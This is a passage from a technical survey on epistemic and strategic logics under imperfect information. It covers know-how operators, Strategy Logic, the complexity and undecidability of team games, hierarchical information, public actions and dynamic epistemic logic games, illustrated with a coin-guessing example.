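The logician Yanjing Wang took a different approach in 2015. Instead of building "knows how" from separate operators for knowledge and ability, Wang introduced a single operator. Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ whenever ψ is true:

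Kh(ψ, φ) is true if and only if there is one finite sequence of actions that, from every state where ψ is true, can always be completed and always ends in a state where φ is true.

In the guessing game after the toss, Kh(heads, win) is true because "say heads" works from every state where the coin shows heads. Kh(tails, win) is likewise true. But Kh(heads or tails, win) is false, because no single answer works in both cases. The definition thus puts "there is a plan" before "in every state", as *de re* knowledge does.

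Requiring a fixed sequence of actions rules out policies such as "look, then turn the coin if it shows tails", which can succeed where no fixed sequence does. In 2017 Fervari, Herzig, Li and Wang therefore replaced sequences with uniform strategies. In their logic, an agent that knows how to achieve φ also knows how to reach a state where it knows φ. ATL's ability operators do not require this, so an agent can have a winning strategy without finding out that it has won.

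Wang's approach gives simple laws for know-how. For example, an agent that knows how to get from ψ to χ, and from χ to φ, knows how to get from ψ to φ. But the know-how operator doesn't name the plan or strategy, so a formula cannot give the same strategy to two agents or compare it with an alternative.

### Strategy Logic

Strategy Logic makes such comparisons possible by naming strategies. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) extends it to agents with limited observation. One operator means "there is a strategy x that depends only on observation o", and another, written (a, x), means "agent a plays x". Because the observation is tied to the strategy rather than the player, a formula can describe a robot that loses a sensor and must continue with a strategy that uses less information.

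The logic can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own. Suppose b now places the coin under the cup, a names a side, and b wins if a is wrong. An equilibrium exists if there are strategies x for a and y for b such that both of these conditions hold:

- If some strategy x′ for a wins against y, then x wins against y.
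- If some strategy y′ for b wins against x, then y wins against x.

Each player's strategies must all use that player's own observation. If a cannot see the coin and the players do not choose at random, there is no equilibrium, because whoever loses could have won by choosing the other side. If a can see the coin, a can always win by naming the side it sees. This strategy forms an equilibrium with any strategy for b, because b cannot do better by changing.

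ATL cannot express this. Its coalition operator fixes one group's strategies and lets everyone else do anything, so a formula cannot hold b's strategy fixed while varying a's.

Strategy Logic can also show exactly where objective and subjective ability differ. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines both in a version of the logic with knowledge operators. For a single agent, with x ranging over uniform strategies, the definitions amount to the first two lines below. The third gives *de dicto* knowledge for comparison.

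- objective: there is an x such that, if a plays x, a wins on every path
- subjective: there is an x such that, if a plays x, a knows that it wins on every path
- *de dicto*: a knows that there is an x such that, if a plays x, a wins on every path

For a coalition, He and colleagues replace "a knows" in the second line with "every member knows".

What an agent knows can also depend on whether it knows the other agents' strategies. Suppose b has peeked and follows the strategy "cough if it is heads, otherwise stay silent". When b coughs, a can learn that the coin is heads only if a knows this strategy. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (2018) found two meanings of "knows" in the literature, one in work on designing distributed programs and the other in epistemic logics of strategy. Huang and van der Meyden (2018), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, make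 the choice explicit by recording every agent's strategy as part of the state. A formula can then express what a would know if it knew b's strategy. The Hanabi conventions in the previous section worked the same way as the cough.

### Uniformity as a comparison between runs

Most of these logics take "there is a strategy" to mean that there is a uniform strategy. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) instead quantifies over all strategies and makes it possible to express in a formula that a particular one is uniform.

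Such a formula has to compare different runs of the game. Suppose the coin shows heads and a says heads. To tell whether a's strategy was uniform, we also have to know what a would have said if the coin had shown tails. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs a hyperproperty. Many security requirements are hyperproperties, such as the requirement that changing a secret input does not change what the public can observe.

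Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, use this to connect two logics that researchers had developed separately. One is Strategy Logic with imperfect information. The other, HyperSL, assumes that strategies can use complete information, but can compare several runs. To translate the first into the second, they add a condition to every quantifier over strategies. For agent a and strategy x, it requires the following of any two runs in which a plays x:

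a takes the same action in both runs for as long as they look the same to a.

The strategy "say heads at w1 and tails at w2" fails this test because agent a gives different answers in the run with heads and the run with tails, which it cannot tell apart until it answers.

The reverse translation replaces the original game with several copies played side by side, one for each run that the formula compares. Imperfect information keeps the runs independent, because the strategies for each copy may depend only on what happens in that copy.

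The two logics are therefore equally expressive, though the result does not cover formulas that place a claim about strategies inside a claim about time, such as "eventually, a will have a winning strategy". Checking whether a formula holds in a given game is undecidable in both logics, but a method that works for a special case of one may now carry over to the other.

### Changing the available actions

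In all the games so far, the rules specify in advance which actions are available in each state, but an opponent may also remove options during play. In a sabotage game, a runner tries to reach a goal in a network while a demon deletes one connection per round. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (Gierasimczuk and Thoft, 2026) describes such games in ATL*, a more flexible version of ATL, by including the remaining connections in each state. This approach also covers games in which both players move at the same time, which the older logic of sabotage could not describe.

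Sometimes an agent's available actions are changed from outside the game, for example when an engineer gives a robot a new skill. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) adds operators to ATL that grant actions to agents or take them away in every state where a given condition is true. Since agents know which actions they have, such a change also gives them information. An agent that receives an action only where φ is true can afterwards tell the states where φ is true from those where it is false. The update can also give other agents this information. A public announcement is the special case that grants no actions and informs every agent.

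In their example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three places: a salon, a warm balcony and Bob's room. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way. From the salon, Bob's room is one step to the right or two steps to the left, but robot 2 cannot move right. Robot 1 can tell only whether it is in Bob's room, from the strength of the Wi-Fi signal. Robot 2 can tell only whether it is on the balcony, from the temperature. The robots are in the salon, and the goal is to reach Bob's room in one step.

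| Robot 2 may now move right | Who learns the condition | Can the robots reach Bob's room in one step? |
|---|---|---|
| everywhere | both | No. The condition is true everywhere, so neither learns where it is. |
| everywhere except Bob's room | robot 2 | No. Robot 2 knows it is in the salon, but robot 1 thinks they may be on the balcony, where the right move is left. |
| only in the salon | both | Yes. Both know they are in the salon and should move right. |

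After the first update, the robots have every action they need but lack the knowledge to use them. Each robot knows beforehand that the third update would provide both the actions and the knowledge, so either robot could ask for that update.

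## The cost of deciding whether a winning strategy exists

In the examples so far, a few lines of reasoning were enough to tell whether a player or team could win. Larger games need an algorithm, and how much computation it needs depends mainly on how many players have to coordinate and how much they remember. Most of the results below assume that the input is an explicit graph, which lists every position and move in the game.

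If the players see everything, a reachability game, in which the player tries to reach a goal position, can be solved in polynomial time, and the problem is P-complete. An algorithm marks the goal positions, then repeatedly marks every position where the player has an action that leads only to marked positions, until nothing changes. The player can win from exactly the marked positions.

### One player against an adversary

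Suppose b hides the coin under the cup, either way up, and a names a side. If a is right, a wins; otherwise the coin stays as it is and a guesses again. The game has four positions: start, heads, tails and won. Agent a can see whether it has won, but cannot tell heads from tails.

The marking algorithm would mark both heads and tails, but with a different answer for each, and a cannot follow that strategy. John Reif's solution was to replace the positions of the game with sets of positions, each containing everything the player considers possible at some moment. The new game starts from the set {start}. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, give the rule for updating such a knowledge set K when the player takes an action and then makes an observation:

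new K = (positions the action can lead to from K) ∩ (positions that fit the observation)

In the coin game, the rule gives these moves, leaving out guesses that a already knows to be wrong:

```
{start}         --b hides the coin-->  {heads, tails}
{heads, tails}  --say heads-->         {won} or {tails}
{heads, tails}  --say tails-->         {won} or {heads}
{tails}         --say tails-->         {won}
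{heads}         --say heads-->         {won}
```

A player always knows its own knowledge set, so the new game has perfect information and the marking algorithm works. The algorithm marks {won}, then {heads} and {tails}. It then marks {heads, tails}, because saying "heads" from that set leads only to marked sets. So player a can win by saying "heads" and then, if necessary, "tails". Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the player has a winning strategy in the original game exactly when it has one in the game of knowledge sets.

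This strategy needs memory because the covered coin looks the same before both guesses, so a memoryless strategy would give the same answer every time. In reachability games with perfect information, memoryless strategies are always enough.

If b may turn the coin after each wrong guess, either guess leads from {heads, tails} to {won} or back to {heads, tails}. The algorithm never marks {heads, tails}, so a has no strategy that is certain to win. But if a guesses at random, it is wrong k times in a row with probability 1/2^k, so it eventually wins with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues show that deciding whether a player can win with probability 1 by choosing at random is as hard as deciding whether it has a strategy that is certain to win.

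Whether a has a strategy that is certain to win does not depend on what b can see, because such a strategy has to succeed against every possible sequence of moves by b, including those b could make only by luck or by cheating.

### Where the exponential cost comes from

A game with n positions has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of positions. The coin game has 15 such sets, and play reaches only five of them. A game with 40 positions has more than a trillion.

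An algorithm can often avoid listing every knowledge set. A strategy that wins from one knowledge set also wins from any subset of it, because the player has fewer possibilities to handle. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore store only the winning sets that are not contained in larger winning sets. In the coin game, storing {heads, tails} makes it unnecessary to store {heads} or {tails}. The method still takes exponential time in the worst case.

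No algorithm can do fundamentally better, because Reif showed that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) gives a proof in which a player in a small game must carry out a large computation. The player, called Constructor, writes out the run of a computer with limited memory, one symbol at a time, as a sequence of configurations, or complete snapshots of the computer. Once during the game, an opponent called Verifier may secretly note the number of one memory cell and the three symbols written at that point. When Constructor reaches the same place in the next configuration, Verifier checks that the new symbol obeys the computer's rules.

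The game graph stays small because it has to record only one cell number and a few symbols. But since Constructor does not know which cell Verifier is checking, Constructor has to get every cell right. In the next step of the proof, the opponent decides some of the computer's steps. Computations of this kind can solve every problem in EXPTIME.

### Two players with different information

Suppose a and b are now a team playing against their environment. Agent a can use its knowledge set to determine which positions are possible, but it also has to anticipate b's moves, which depend on what b has observed. Agent b has the same problem with a. An algorithm would have to keep track of what each agent knows about the other's knowledge, and this nesting can grow without limit, as in the two armies problem.

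Peterson and Reif proved in 1979 that no algorithm can decide whether such a team has a winning strategy, as Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015) report in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*. Pnueli and Rosner proved a similar result in 1990 for programs that run on separate processors. Their proof turns any Turing machine into a game that the team can win exactly when the machine halts. *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) explains that the proof relies on neither player seeing the other's inputs or outputs.

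In a simplified version, a and b sit in separate rooms. The environment gives each of them a start signal that the other cannot hear. From then on, each player has to write out configurations of the Turing machine, one after another, until the machine halts. The rules of the game are:

- Each player's first configuration must be the machine's initial one, C0.
- If both players started together, they must write the same thing.
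- If a started exactly one configuration before b, what a writes must always be the machine's next step after what b is writing at the time.

```
started together:    a:  C0  C1  C2  C3
                     b:  C0  C1  C2  C3

a one step ahead:    a:  C0  C1  C2  C3
                     b:      C0  C1  C2
```

As *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) describes it, the environment controls the distance between the two simulations, and neither player has any information about it. Each player therefore has to write the same text no matter when the other started. When b is writing C0, a may be writing its second configuration, which must therefore be C1. The players may also have started together, so b's second configuration must be C1 too. Agent a's third configuration must follow from b's second, so it is C2. The same reasoning fixes every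 later configuration, so the players can be sure of passing only if they write out the machine's actual run.

Both proofs rely on a hidden check. In the one-player game, Verifier has to remember a cell number, so a graph of a given size can check only a limited amount of memory. With two players, the environment checks one player's text against the other's, and it needs to compare only a few neighbouring symbols at a time, however long the tape becomes.

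Janin showed in 2007 that a team can also have a winning strategy that no machine with finite memory could carry out. This can happen when the players must avoid mistakes forever, because they may need to write out a run that neither ends nor repeats.

### What this means for ATL

ATL can express the claim that a team has a winning strategy, so checking ATL formulas is also undecidable if agents have perfect recall and imperfect information. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced this result on the basis of unpublished work by Yannakakis, and other authors repeated it for years although nobody had published a proof. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, supplied one. They turn a Turing machine into a game with three agents, in which the formula

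⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok

is true exactly when the machine never halts. The formula means that agents 1 and 2 can make sure that nothing ever goes wrong.

Their proof does not ask anyone to write out configurations over time. It represents the tape by different histories of the same length, with one history for each cell and others for the separators between cells. Agent 3's choices determine which history takes place. Suppose the machine's head is at some cell and has to move right:

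1. In the history for that cell, agent 1 must choose the action that stands for this move, or something goes wrong.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this history from the one for the separator on the right, so a uniform strategy makes it choose the same action there.
3. After that, agent 2 must repeat the action at the separator.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell the separator's history from the next cell's, so it also takes the action at the next cell, and the head arrives there.

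The uniformity condition thus carries information from one cell to the next. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. Dima and Ţiplea note that the construction also works if the agents must know which strategy wins. Berthon and colleagues note that the problem is already undecidable for the single formula ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ F p, so the difficulty is not limited to goals that must hold forever.

### Players without memory

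The problem becomes decidable if strategies must be memoryless, because a finite game has only finitely many such strategies. A memoryless strategy is a table with one action for each observation. An algorithm can guess a table for every team member, delete the moves that the tables rule out, and check in polynomial time whether every remaining path reaches the goal. Deciding whether a team has a memoryless winning strategy is therefore in NP.

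An ATL formula can contain several claims about strategies, including negated and nested ones. An algorithm can evaluate these from the innermost outwards, using an NP solver. Checking ATL under imperfect information is therefore in Delta-2-P, and it is complete for that class, according to *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023). With perfect information, the problem is only P-complete.

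The answers for memoryless agents may be wrong for agents that remember, as the first coin game above shows.

### Compact descriptions

People who check real systems rarely list every position. The model checkers MCMAS, MCK and NuSMV, which test whether a system satisfies a formula, accept descriptions in terms of variables and rules for changing them. As in planning, such a description can be exponentially shorter than the full list, so results for explicit graphs can understate the computation needed to check a real system.

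He and colleagues determined the computational complexity of checking formulas from several logics on such descriptions when agents use memoryless strategies. The logics include Coalition Logic, the part of ATL limited to the next step, and ATL*, which allows more complex goals.

| Logic | Explicit graph | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic, objective ability | P | PSPACE-complete |
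| Coalition Logic, subjective ability | between NP and Delta-2-P | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL | Delta-2-P-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL* | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge operators | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

P^NEXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time with a polynomial number of switches between "there is a choice" and "for every choice".

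The result for ATL corrects a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which classified the problem as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found mistakes in both halves of the earlier proof. The hardness half used a formula about the next step only, but a PSPACE algorithm can decide such formulas on the objective reading. The half showing membership in NEXP used an algorithm that switches between the two kinds of choice, which NEXP does not allow.

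NEXP is enough for a single claim that a team has a strategy, because an algorithm can guess the exponentially large table and check it. Nested and negated claims add further difficulty. In He and colleagues' proof, a team has to answer a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which may depend on the answers to earlier ones. An opponent may challenge any earlier answer. If the team answered "yes", it has to win from that question. If it answered "no", a nested part of the formula requires that the team have no winning strategy from there.

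The two rows for Coalition Logic differ because objective ability depends only on the team's action in the current position. Subjective ability requires one strategy that works in every position the team members consider possible, and a compact description can make the number of these positions exponential.

MCMAS supports ATL but not ATL*, and He and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because ATL* is harder to check on explicit graphs. This difference disappears on compact descriptions, so they ask whether developers could extend MCMAS to ATL* efficiently.

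The form of the input can hide how much harder imperfect information makes a problem. Kupferman and Vardi argued that hidden information does not change the complexity class of constructing a program from a temporal formula. Chatterjee and colleagues reply that this is because the formula is already a compact description. If the input is an explicit graph, imperfect information raises the complexity of solving a reachability game from P to EXPTIME.

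### Hierarchical information

Researchers have two main ways to make team games with perfect recall decidable. One is to require hierarchical information, which means the team members can be ordered so that each knows at least as much as the next. In the simplest version, whenever player i comes before player j, any two positions that look the same to i also look the same to j. Two players with the same information are a special case, and an algorithm can treat them as one player.

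Under this condition, i can work out everything j has seen and, if i knows j's strategy, everything j will do. This avoids an endless regress in which each player reasons about what the other thinks. Berwanger and colleagues describe an algorithm, due to Pnueli and Rosner and to Kupferman and Vardi, that first solves the game as if the best-informed player made everyone's moves. It then goes down the order and discards strategies that require a less-informed player to use information it lacks.

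If information in the Turing machine game were hierarchical, a could, for example, also hear b's start signal. The players could then agree that b will write a false run, and a could adjust its text to pass whichever check applies. The rules would no longer force them to simulate the machine.

The method's complexity grows as n nested exponentials for n players, and Peterson and Reif proved that this growth is unavoidable. The condition also excludes many ordinary teams, such as two robots that each have a sensor the other lacks. In networks with fixed communication channels, the problem becomes undecidable whenever two processes each know something the other doesn't, a situation that *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) calls an information fork.

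Games allow more flexibility than fixed networks, and Berwanger and colleagues relax the condition in three ways:

- A player may infer what a less-informed teammate sees instead of seeing it directly. For example, if b sees a light that changes every round, a can work out its state by counting.
- The order of the players may change during the game, so that the one who knows less at first later knows more.
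- The players may have incomparable information for a while, as long as the order keeps returning. Berwanger and colleagues prove this case for goals that depend only on what all players can observe.

The problem remains decidable in all three cases, and whenever a team can win, it can do so with finite memory. Testing whether a game meets one of these conditions takes fairly little computation, but solving the game takes as much as before.

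These results extend to ATL*. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) proves that if an algorithm can solve the games in some class from any reachable position, ATL* is decidable on that class. The method evaluates the innermost strategy claim at every position, marks the positions where it is true, treats the mark as an ordinary fact, and repeats these steps for the next enclosing claim.

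### Strategy Logic and Nash equilibria

This inside-out method does not work for Strategy Logic, because a claim inside a formula can depend on which of infinitely many strategies the outer part has already assigned to players. Berthon and colleagues restrict the formula and the game together. They call the combination hierarchical if, reading the formula from the outside in, each new strategy can use at least as much information as those before it. A program can test this in linear time. If the combination is hierarchical, checking the formula is decidable even when "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" alternate.

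The time needed to decide whether a winning strategy exists depends on the formula's simulation depth, which reflects how many computationally demanding automaton operations the formula requires. For formulas of simulation depth at most k, the problem is complete for (k + 1)-fold exponential time.

The formula stating that a Nash equilibrium exists does not seem to fit this restriction. In the version of the coin game where b hides the coin and a has one guess, the formula first quantifies over strategies x for a, who cannot see the coin, and then over strategies y for b, who can. It must then quantify over a's alternative strategies x′ to state that none of them does better for a than x. Since x′ comes after y but uses less information, the formula is not hierarchical.

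Berthon and colleagues solve this in the conference version of their work by letting x′ use more information than a has. This does not change which combinations of strategies are equilibria. Once b's strategy is fixed, and nobody chooses at random, each alternative strategy for a leads to exactly one course of play, which a could also produce by following a fixed list of actions without observing anything. If b puts the coin heads up, for example, "say heads" wins whether or not a can see the coin. The existence of a Nash equilibrium is therefore decidable in games with hierarchical observation when strategies are deterministic.

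### Public actions

The other way to make team games decidable is to require that everyone observe every action. The players may still start with private information. In Battleship, for example, each player places ships in secret, but both observe every shot after that.

Under this restriction, a player can be unsure only about how the game started. If the starting position and the actions together determine what happens, an algorithm can list the possible starting positions and update each one after every action. The list never grows, for the same reason that public actions never enlarge an epistemic model. The environment also cannot give a and b separate start signals, so it cannot force them to simulate a Turing machine.

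*Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, shows that checking formulas about both strategies and knowledge is 2EXPTIME-complete for such systems, so the worst-case running time grows as two nested exponentials. The number of exponentials does not increase with the number of players, as it does with hierarchical information, and no player has to know more than another. *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* shows that checking is also decidable for a version of Strategy Logic, but no fixed number of nested exponentials is enough for all formulas.

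Requiring all actions to be public rules out secrecy during play, including private messages, secret peeks at the coin and hidden moves under the cup. Maubert and colleagues apply both restrictions, hierarchical information and public actions, to games built from event models.

### Bounded memory

One can limit how much players remember instead of restricting what they observe. Making each player's memory part of the position reduces this case to the memoryless one. In the coin game, agent a needs only one bit to record whether it has already guessed. It sees this bit and changes it as part of its action, so "say heads, then tails" becomes a memoryless strategy in the larger game.

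Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of memory states a player can be in. A single player needs at most one bit per position, which is enough to store its current knowledge set. For teams, no computable function of the game's size gives an amount of memory that is always sufficient, for the same reason that none can limit the length of an epistemic plan. A search that limits the players' memory can therefore miss a team's winning strategy.

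For reachability games, a search that increases the memory allowed step by step will eventually find a winning strategy if one exists, because a strategy that is certain to reach the goal does so within some fixed number of moves. If the team has to avoid mistakes forever, the search can fail, since the only winning strategies may need infinite memory.

### Approximate methods

Some methods keep perfect recall but do not always give an answer. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) removes imperfect information by extracting parts of the model in which the problem is decidable, then uses the results to check the original formula. The method is sound but not complete, so its answers are correct but it cannot settle every case. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, in *An Abstraction-Based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties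 in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the game with a simpler one that has perfect information and three truth values: true, false and undefined. A result of true or false also holds in the original game, but a result of undefined leaves the question open.

Jamroga and Kurpiewski give up certainty of winning instead. Their algorithm is for memoryless agents and starts with a strategy that would win if the agent could see everything. Such a strategy usually contains conflicts, which are pairs of positions that the agent cannot tell apart but for which the strategy prescribes different actions. The algorithm repeatedly changes the strategy to remove conflicts and narrow the range of possible outcomes. If it removes every conflict and the strategy still wins, it has found a solution. If time runs out, it returns the best strategy found so far.

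The tests of the algorithm used randomly generated games with up to 1,000 positions, ten games for each setting, and excluded games that the agent could not win even with perfect information. When only a few positions looked alike to the agent, the algorithm removed every conflict in every game. When up to a tenth of all positions could look alike, it removed about 40% of the conflicts in the larger games and found a conflict-free strategy in one game in ten. A competing method that searches directly through uniform strategies failed to finish within 90 seconds on random games with 100 or more positions.

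In a second test, a drone with faulty GPS had to measure air pollution while the wind sometimes blew it off course. The algorithm found conflict-free strategies in 60% of cases. For teams of two drones, it improved one drone's strategy at a time. It succeeded in 60% of the smaller games and 40% of the larger ones, which had about 31,000 positions.

The algorithm works best when few positions look alike, because it then has fewer conflicts to remove, while direct search gets easier as more positions look alike, because there are fewer uniform strategies to try. Jamroga and Kurpiewski therefore recommend their method as a complement to direct search. If some conflicts remain, the agent cannot follow the strategy as it stands and has to pick one action for positions that may need different ones. The remaining conflicts do not prove that the agent has no winning strategy.

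## Games built from dynamic epistemic logic

The algorithms in the previous section start from a complete description of the game, including which positions each player can tell apart. With event models, the modeller instead describes the starting situation and the possible events, and product update determines the positions and what each player knows in them.

In 2019 Maubert and colleagues defined such a game by three things:

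- an initial epistemic model with an actual world,
- an event model in which each event belongs to one player,
- a goal formula, which may contain knowledge operators.

The players take turns, each choosing one of its own events whose precondition is true. A position is a world that results from repeated updates, so it records the starting world and every event since. One side tries to reach a position where the goal is true, and the other tries to prevent this.

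The guessing game needs only four events. In this version b hides the coin under the cup, and a then has one guess.

| Event | Player | Effect | Can the other player tell which event it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hide the coin heads up | b | "heads" becomes true | no |
| hide the coin tails up | b | "heads" becomes false | no |
| say "heads" | a | "won" becomes true if the coin shows heads | yes |
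| say "tails" | a | "won" becomes true if the coin shows tails | yes |

The game starts with a single world. After b's move there are two possible positions, which a cannot tell apart because it cannot distinguish the two hiding events. The modeller specifies that a cannot distinguish these events only once, in the event model, however long the game lasts.

### Controllers and players

Maubert and colleagues study two problems that differ in who chooses the events. In controller synthesis, a controller and an environment take turns, and both see everything. The agents only observe, but their knowledge matters because the goal can depend on it. For example, the goal may be for agent a to know which side of the coin is up and for agent b not to know. In distributed synthesis, the agents choose the events themselves, and each member of the team needs a uniform strategy.

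A controller that chose a's answers would win the guessing game because it sees the coin, but agent a has no strategy that is certain to win.

When agents are players, everyone must also know whose turn it is, and a player must know which events it can choose. The announcement "I know it is heads" by agent a meets the second condition, since a knows whether it knows. An event in which a says "It is heads" violates that condition if its only precondition is that the coin is heads. If a had not looked, it could find out how the coin lies by checking whether it was allowed to speak.

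All relations must also be equivalence relations, which excludes the secret peek. Maubert and colleagues find it unclear what a uniform strategy would mean without this condition, though they note that the usual definition also seems to make sense for KD45.

### The cost of an opponent

The table compares their results with those for planning, where nobody opposes the planner.

| Events | Plan | Controller | Team of players |
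|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Public actions | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Propositional actions | decidable | decidable | undecidable for two players, decidable with hierarchical information |
| Any events | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

In the first two rows, a team is no harder to handle than a controller, even though its members see less. This is because a strategy has to win only from the actual starting world. If all events are public, every player can tell apart any two different courses of play from that world. Uniformity then restricts only what a strategy prescribes for other starting worlds, where it does not have to win.

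The 2019 results for teams therefore concern objective ability. If the coin lies heads up, "say heads" counts as a winning strategy for a, even if a has not looked.

Maubert, Murano and colleagues pointed this out in 2020 and corrected the earlier algorithm in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals*. After agent *a* chose an event, the earlier algorithm moved to an arbitrary world that *a* considered possible and also required a win from there. In the example, it would wrongly reject "say heads". The published bounds still hold, because the algorithm can omit this check when there is one starting world and events are public. The 2020 definition also allows several starting worlds. If these include every world that some team member considers possible, a winning strategy is one that every member knows will win.

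### Why announcements limit the length of play

In a model with n worlds, a planner needs at most n − 1 announcements, because it can leave out any that eliminate no worlds. In a game, however, the environment may use its turns to announce things that everyone already knows.

A controller that can win can do so within 2n moves, despite such delays. This is because the set of remaining worlds can only shrink, and the controller never needs to return to an earlier situation, meaning the same remaining worlds with the same player to move.

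The 2019 algorithm stops after n moves, which can be too early. Suppose there are five worlds, the controller has to delete four of them one at a time, and the environment deletes none. The game then takes seven moves, counting the environment's. Doubling the limit fixes this without changing the complexity.

The algorithm tries the possible moves one by one. On the controller's turn, at least one move has to lead to a win, and on the environment's turn, every move has to. The algorithm stores only one line of play at a time, and each line has polynomial length, so polynomial memory is enough.

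The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because such a game can evaluate a formula like "there is an x such that for every y, x or not y". As in Achilleos's NP-hardness proof for a single agent, deleting a variable's world makes the variable false. The controller chooses the value of x and the environment chooses the value of y, while additional worlds make them choose in the right order.

With public actions, play can last exponentially long, as plans can. The model still fits in polynomial memory, but adding an opponent raises the complexity from PSPACE to EXPTIME. The hardness proof uses a game in which two players take turns changing the truth values of their own variables until a formula becomes true. This game needs only one world, so the added complexity comes from changing facts, not from what the players know.

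### A finite graph for propositional events

Although propositional events can enlarge the epistemic model without limit, Maubert and colleagues represent the whole game as a finite graph:

1. The starting positions are the worlds of the initial model. Every other position records only the last event, the current facts and whose turn it is.
2. A player can choose any of its events whose precondition is true given the current facts. The event and its effects determine the next position.
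3. Two later positions look alike to an agent if the agent cannot tell their last events apart.
4. Two courses of play look alike to an agent if they have the same length and look alike at every step.

The current facts are enough for the same reason as in the automata proof for planning, and step 4 recovers exactly the relations that product update would produce. With w worlds in the initial model, e events and m facts, the graph for the controller problem has at most w + 2·e·2^m positions.

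The attack problem has two starting worlds and four events, the messenger's arrival and capture in each direction. Three facts are enough to describe the situation, one for a's decision and two for the messenger's position. If a controller and an environment choose the events, the graph has at most 2 + 2·4·8 = 66 positions, however many messages the generals send. The growing depth of the generals' knowledge can be seen only by comparing longer and longer plays.

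By a known theorem, an algorithm can solve a game on a finite graph with an epistemic goal of depth k in time that grows as k nested exponentials. Here the graph is already exponential in the number of facts, so the total is k + 1 nested exponentials, which matches the bound for planning with propositional actions.

The same construction produces a finite graph with several players for a team, but no algorithm solves all such games. Maubert and colleagues show that propositional events are enough to express a game that Coulombe and Lynch proved undecidable in 2018. In each round, an opponent chooses two bits. Player a sees only the first, player b sees only the second, and each replies with one bit. The four bits control a finite-state machine, and a and b win if it reaches a target state.

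The problem becomes decidable if information is hierarchical in both the initial model and the event model, meaning that the players can be ordered so that each knows at least as much as the next. The open peek, in which a sees the coin while b watches, allows such an order, with a first. If the event model also lets b look at a second coin while a watches, neither player knows at least as much as the other, so decidability is no longer guaranteed.

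### Goals that extend over time

A team may have to maintain a state of knowledge instead of reaching it once. Maubert and colleagues (2020) give the example of drones patrolling an area, where for every zone at least one drone must always know whether the zone is safe. They express such goals in LTLK, a logic that combines knowledge operators with temporal operators such as "always" and "until".

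The problem remains decidable for propositional actions with hierarchical information, but no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds its complexity for teams of every size. It is 2EXPTIME-complete for public actions. The proof again constructs a finite graph, this time using a bound on the number of models. After any sequence of public actions, each starting world has either disappeared or has exactly one successor, in which each fact is true or false. With m worlds and p facts, there are therefore at most (2^p + 1)^m models, or nine for the coin, which has two worlds and one fact. Existing results for games with public actions then apply to this graph.

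With public announcements, deciding whether a winning strategy exists remains PSPACE-complete if the goal does not use "at the next step" or place temporal operators inside knowledge operators, the players move in a fixed rotation, and there is a single starting world. The complexity without these restrictions is open. The proof replaces any winning strategy with an "eager" one, which makes each informative announcement as early as possible. This removes delays without changing the order of the models, so it does not affect whether a goal without "at the next step" is met.

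### Simultaneous moves

Product update performs one event at a time, so these games are turn-based. Also in 2020, Maubert, Pinchinat and colleagues defined an update for simultaneous events in *Concurrent Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Such an update must handle events that conflict. In their example, one robot can push a container right and another can push it left. If both push at once, a scheduler lets one succeed and replaces the other's push with waiting. An onlooker who cannot tell pushing from waiting may not know where the container is or which robot has used energy.

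The problem is to check formulas of ATL* with knowledge operators, under the subjective reading of ability. For public actions, it is 2EXPTIME-complete if everyone can observe the scheduler's choices and different actions remain distinguishable after the scheduler cancels them. For propositional actions with hierarchical information, it is decidable, but again with no fixed number of exponentials bounding the running time. The robot example belongs to the second case because the robots observe everything and the onlookers observe less.

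Pinchinat (2024), in *Strategic Reasoning Under Imperfect Information with Synchronous Semantics*, still cited these two studies for games with several players. More recent work applies similar ideas to particular games. *Reasoning under uncertainty in the game of Cops and Robbers* (2025) uses event models for a pursuit in which players may not see each other. In one version, a round consists of a movement and an "inspection", from which the players learn whether they are in sight of each other. Gierasimczuk and Thoft use an epistemic extension of ATL for sabotage games. In one of their examples, the blocker knows only that the runner is at one of two places, each with a connection to the goal. The blocker would win if it could see the runner, but because it can't, it may delete the wrong connection.

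### Choosing from every possible announcement

A DEL game gives each player a fixed list of events. Other logics ask what agents could achieve if they could announce anything they are able to express. van Ditmarsch (2020), in *To Be Announced*, surveys these logics, of which three are closely related:

- Arbitrary public announcement logic (APAL) has an operator for "there is a true announcement after which φ is true".
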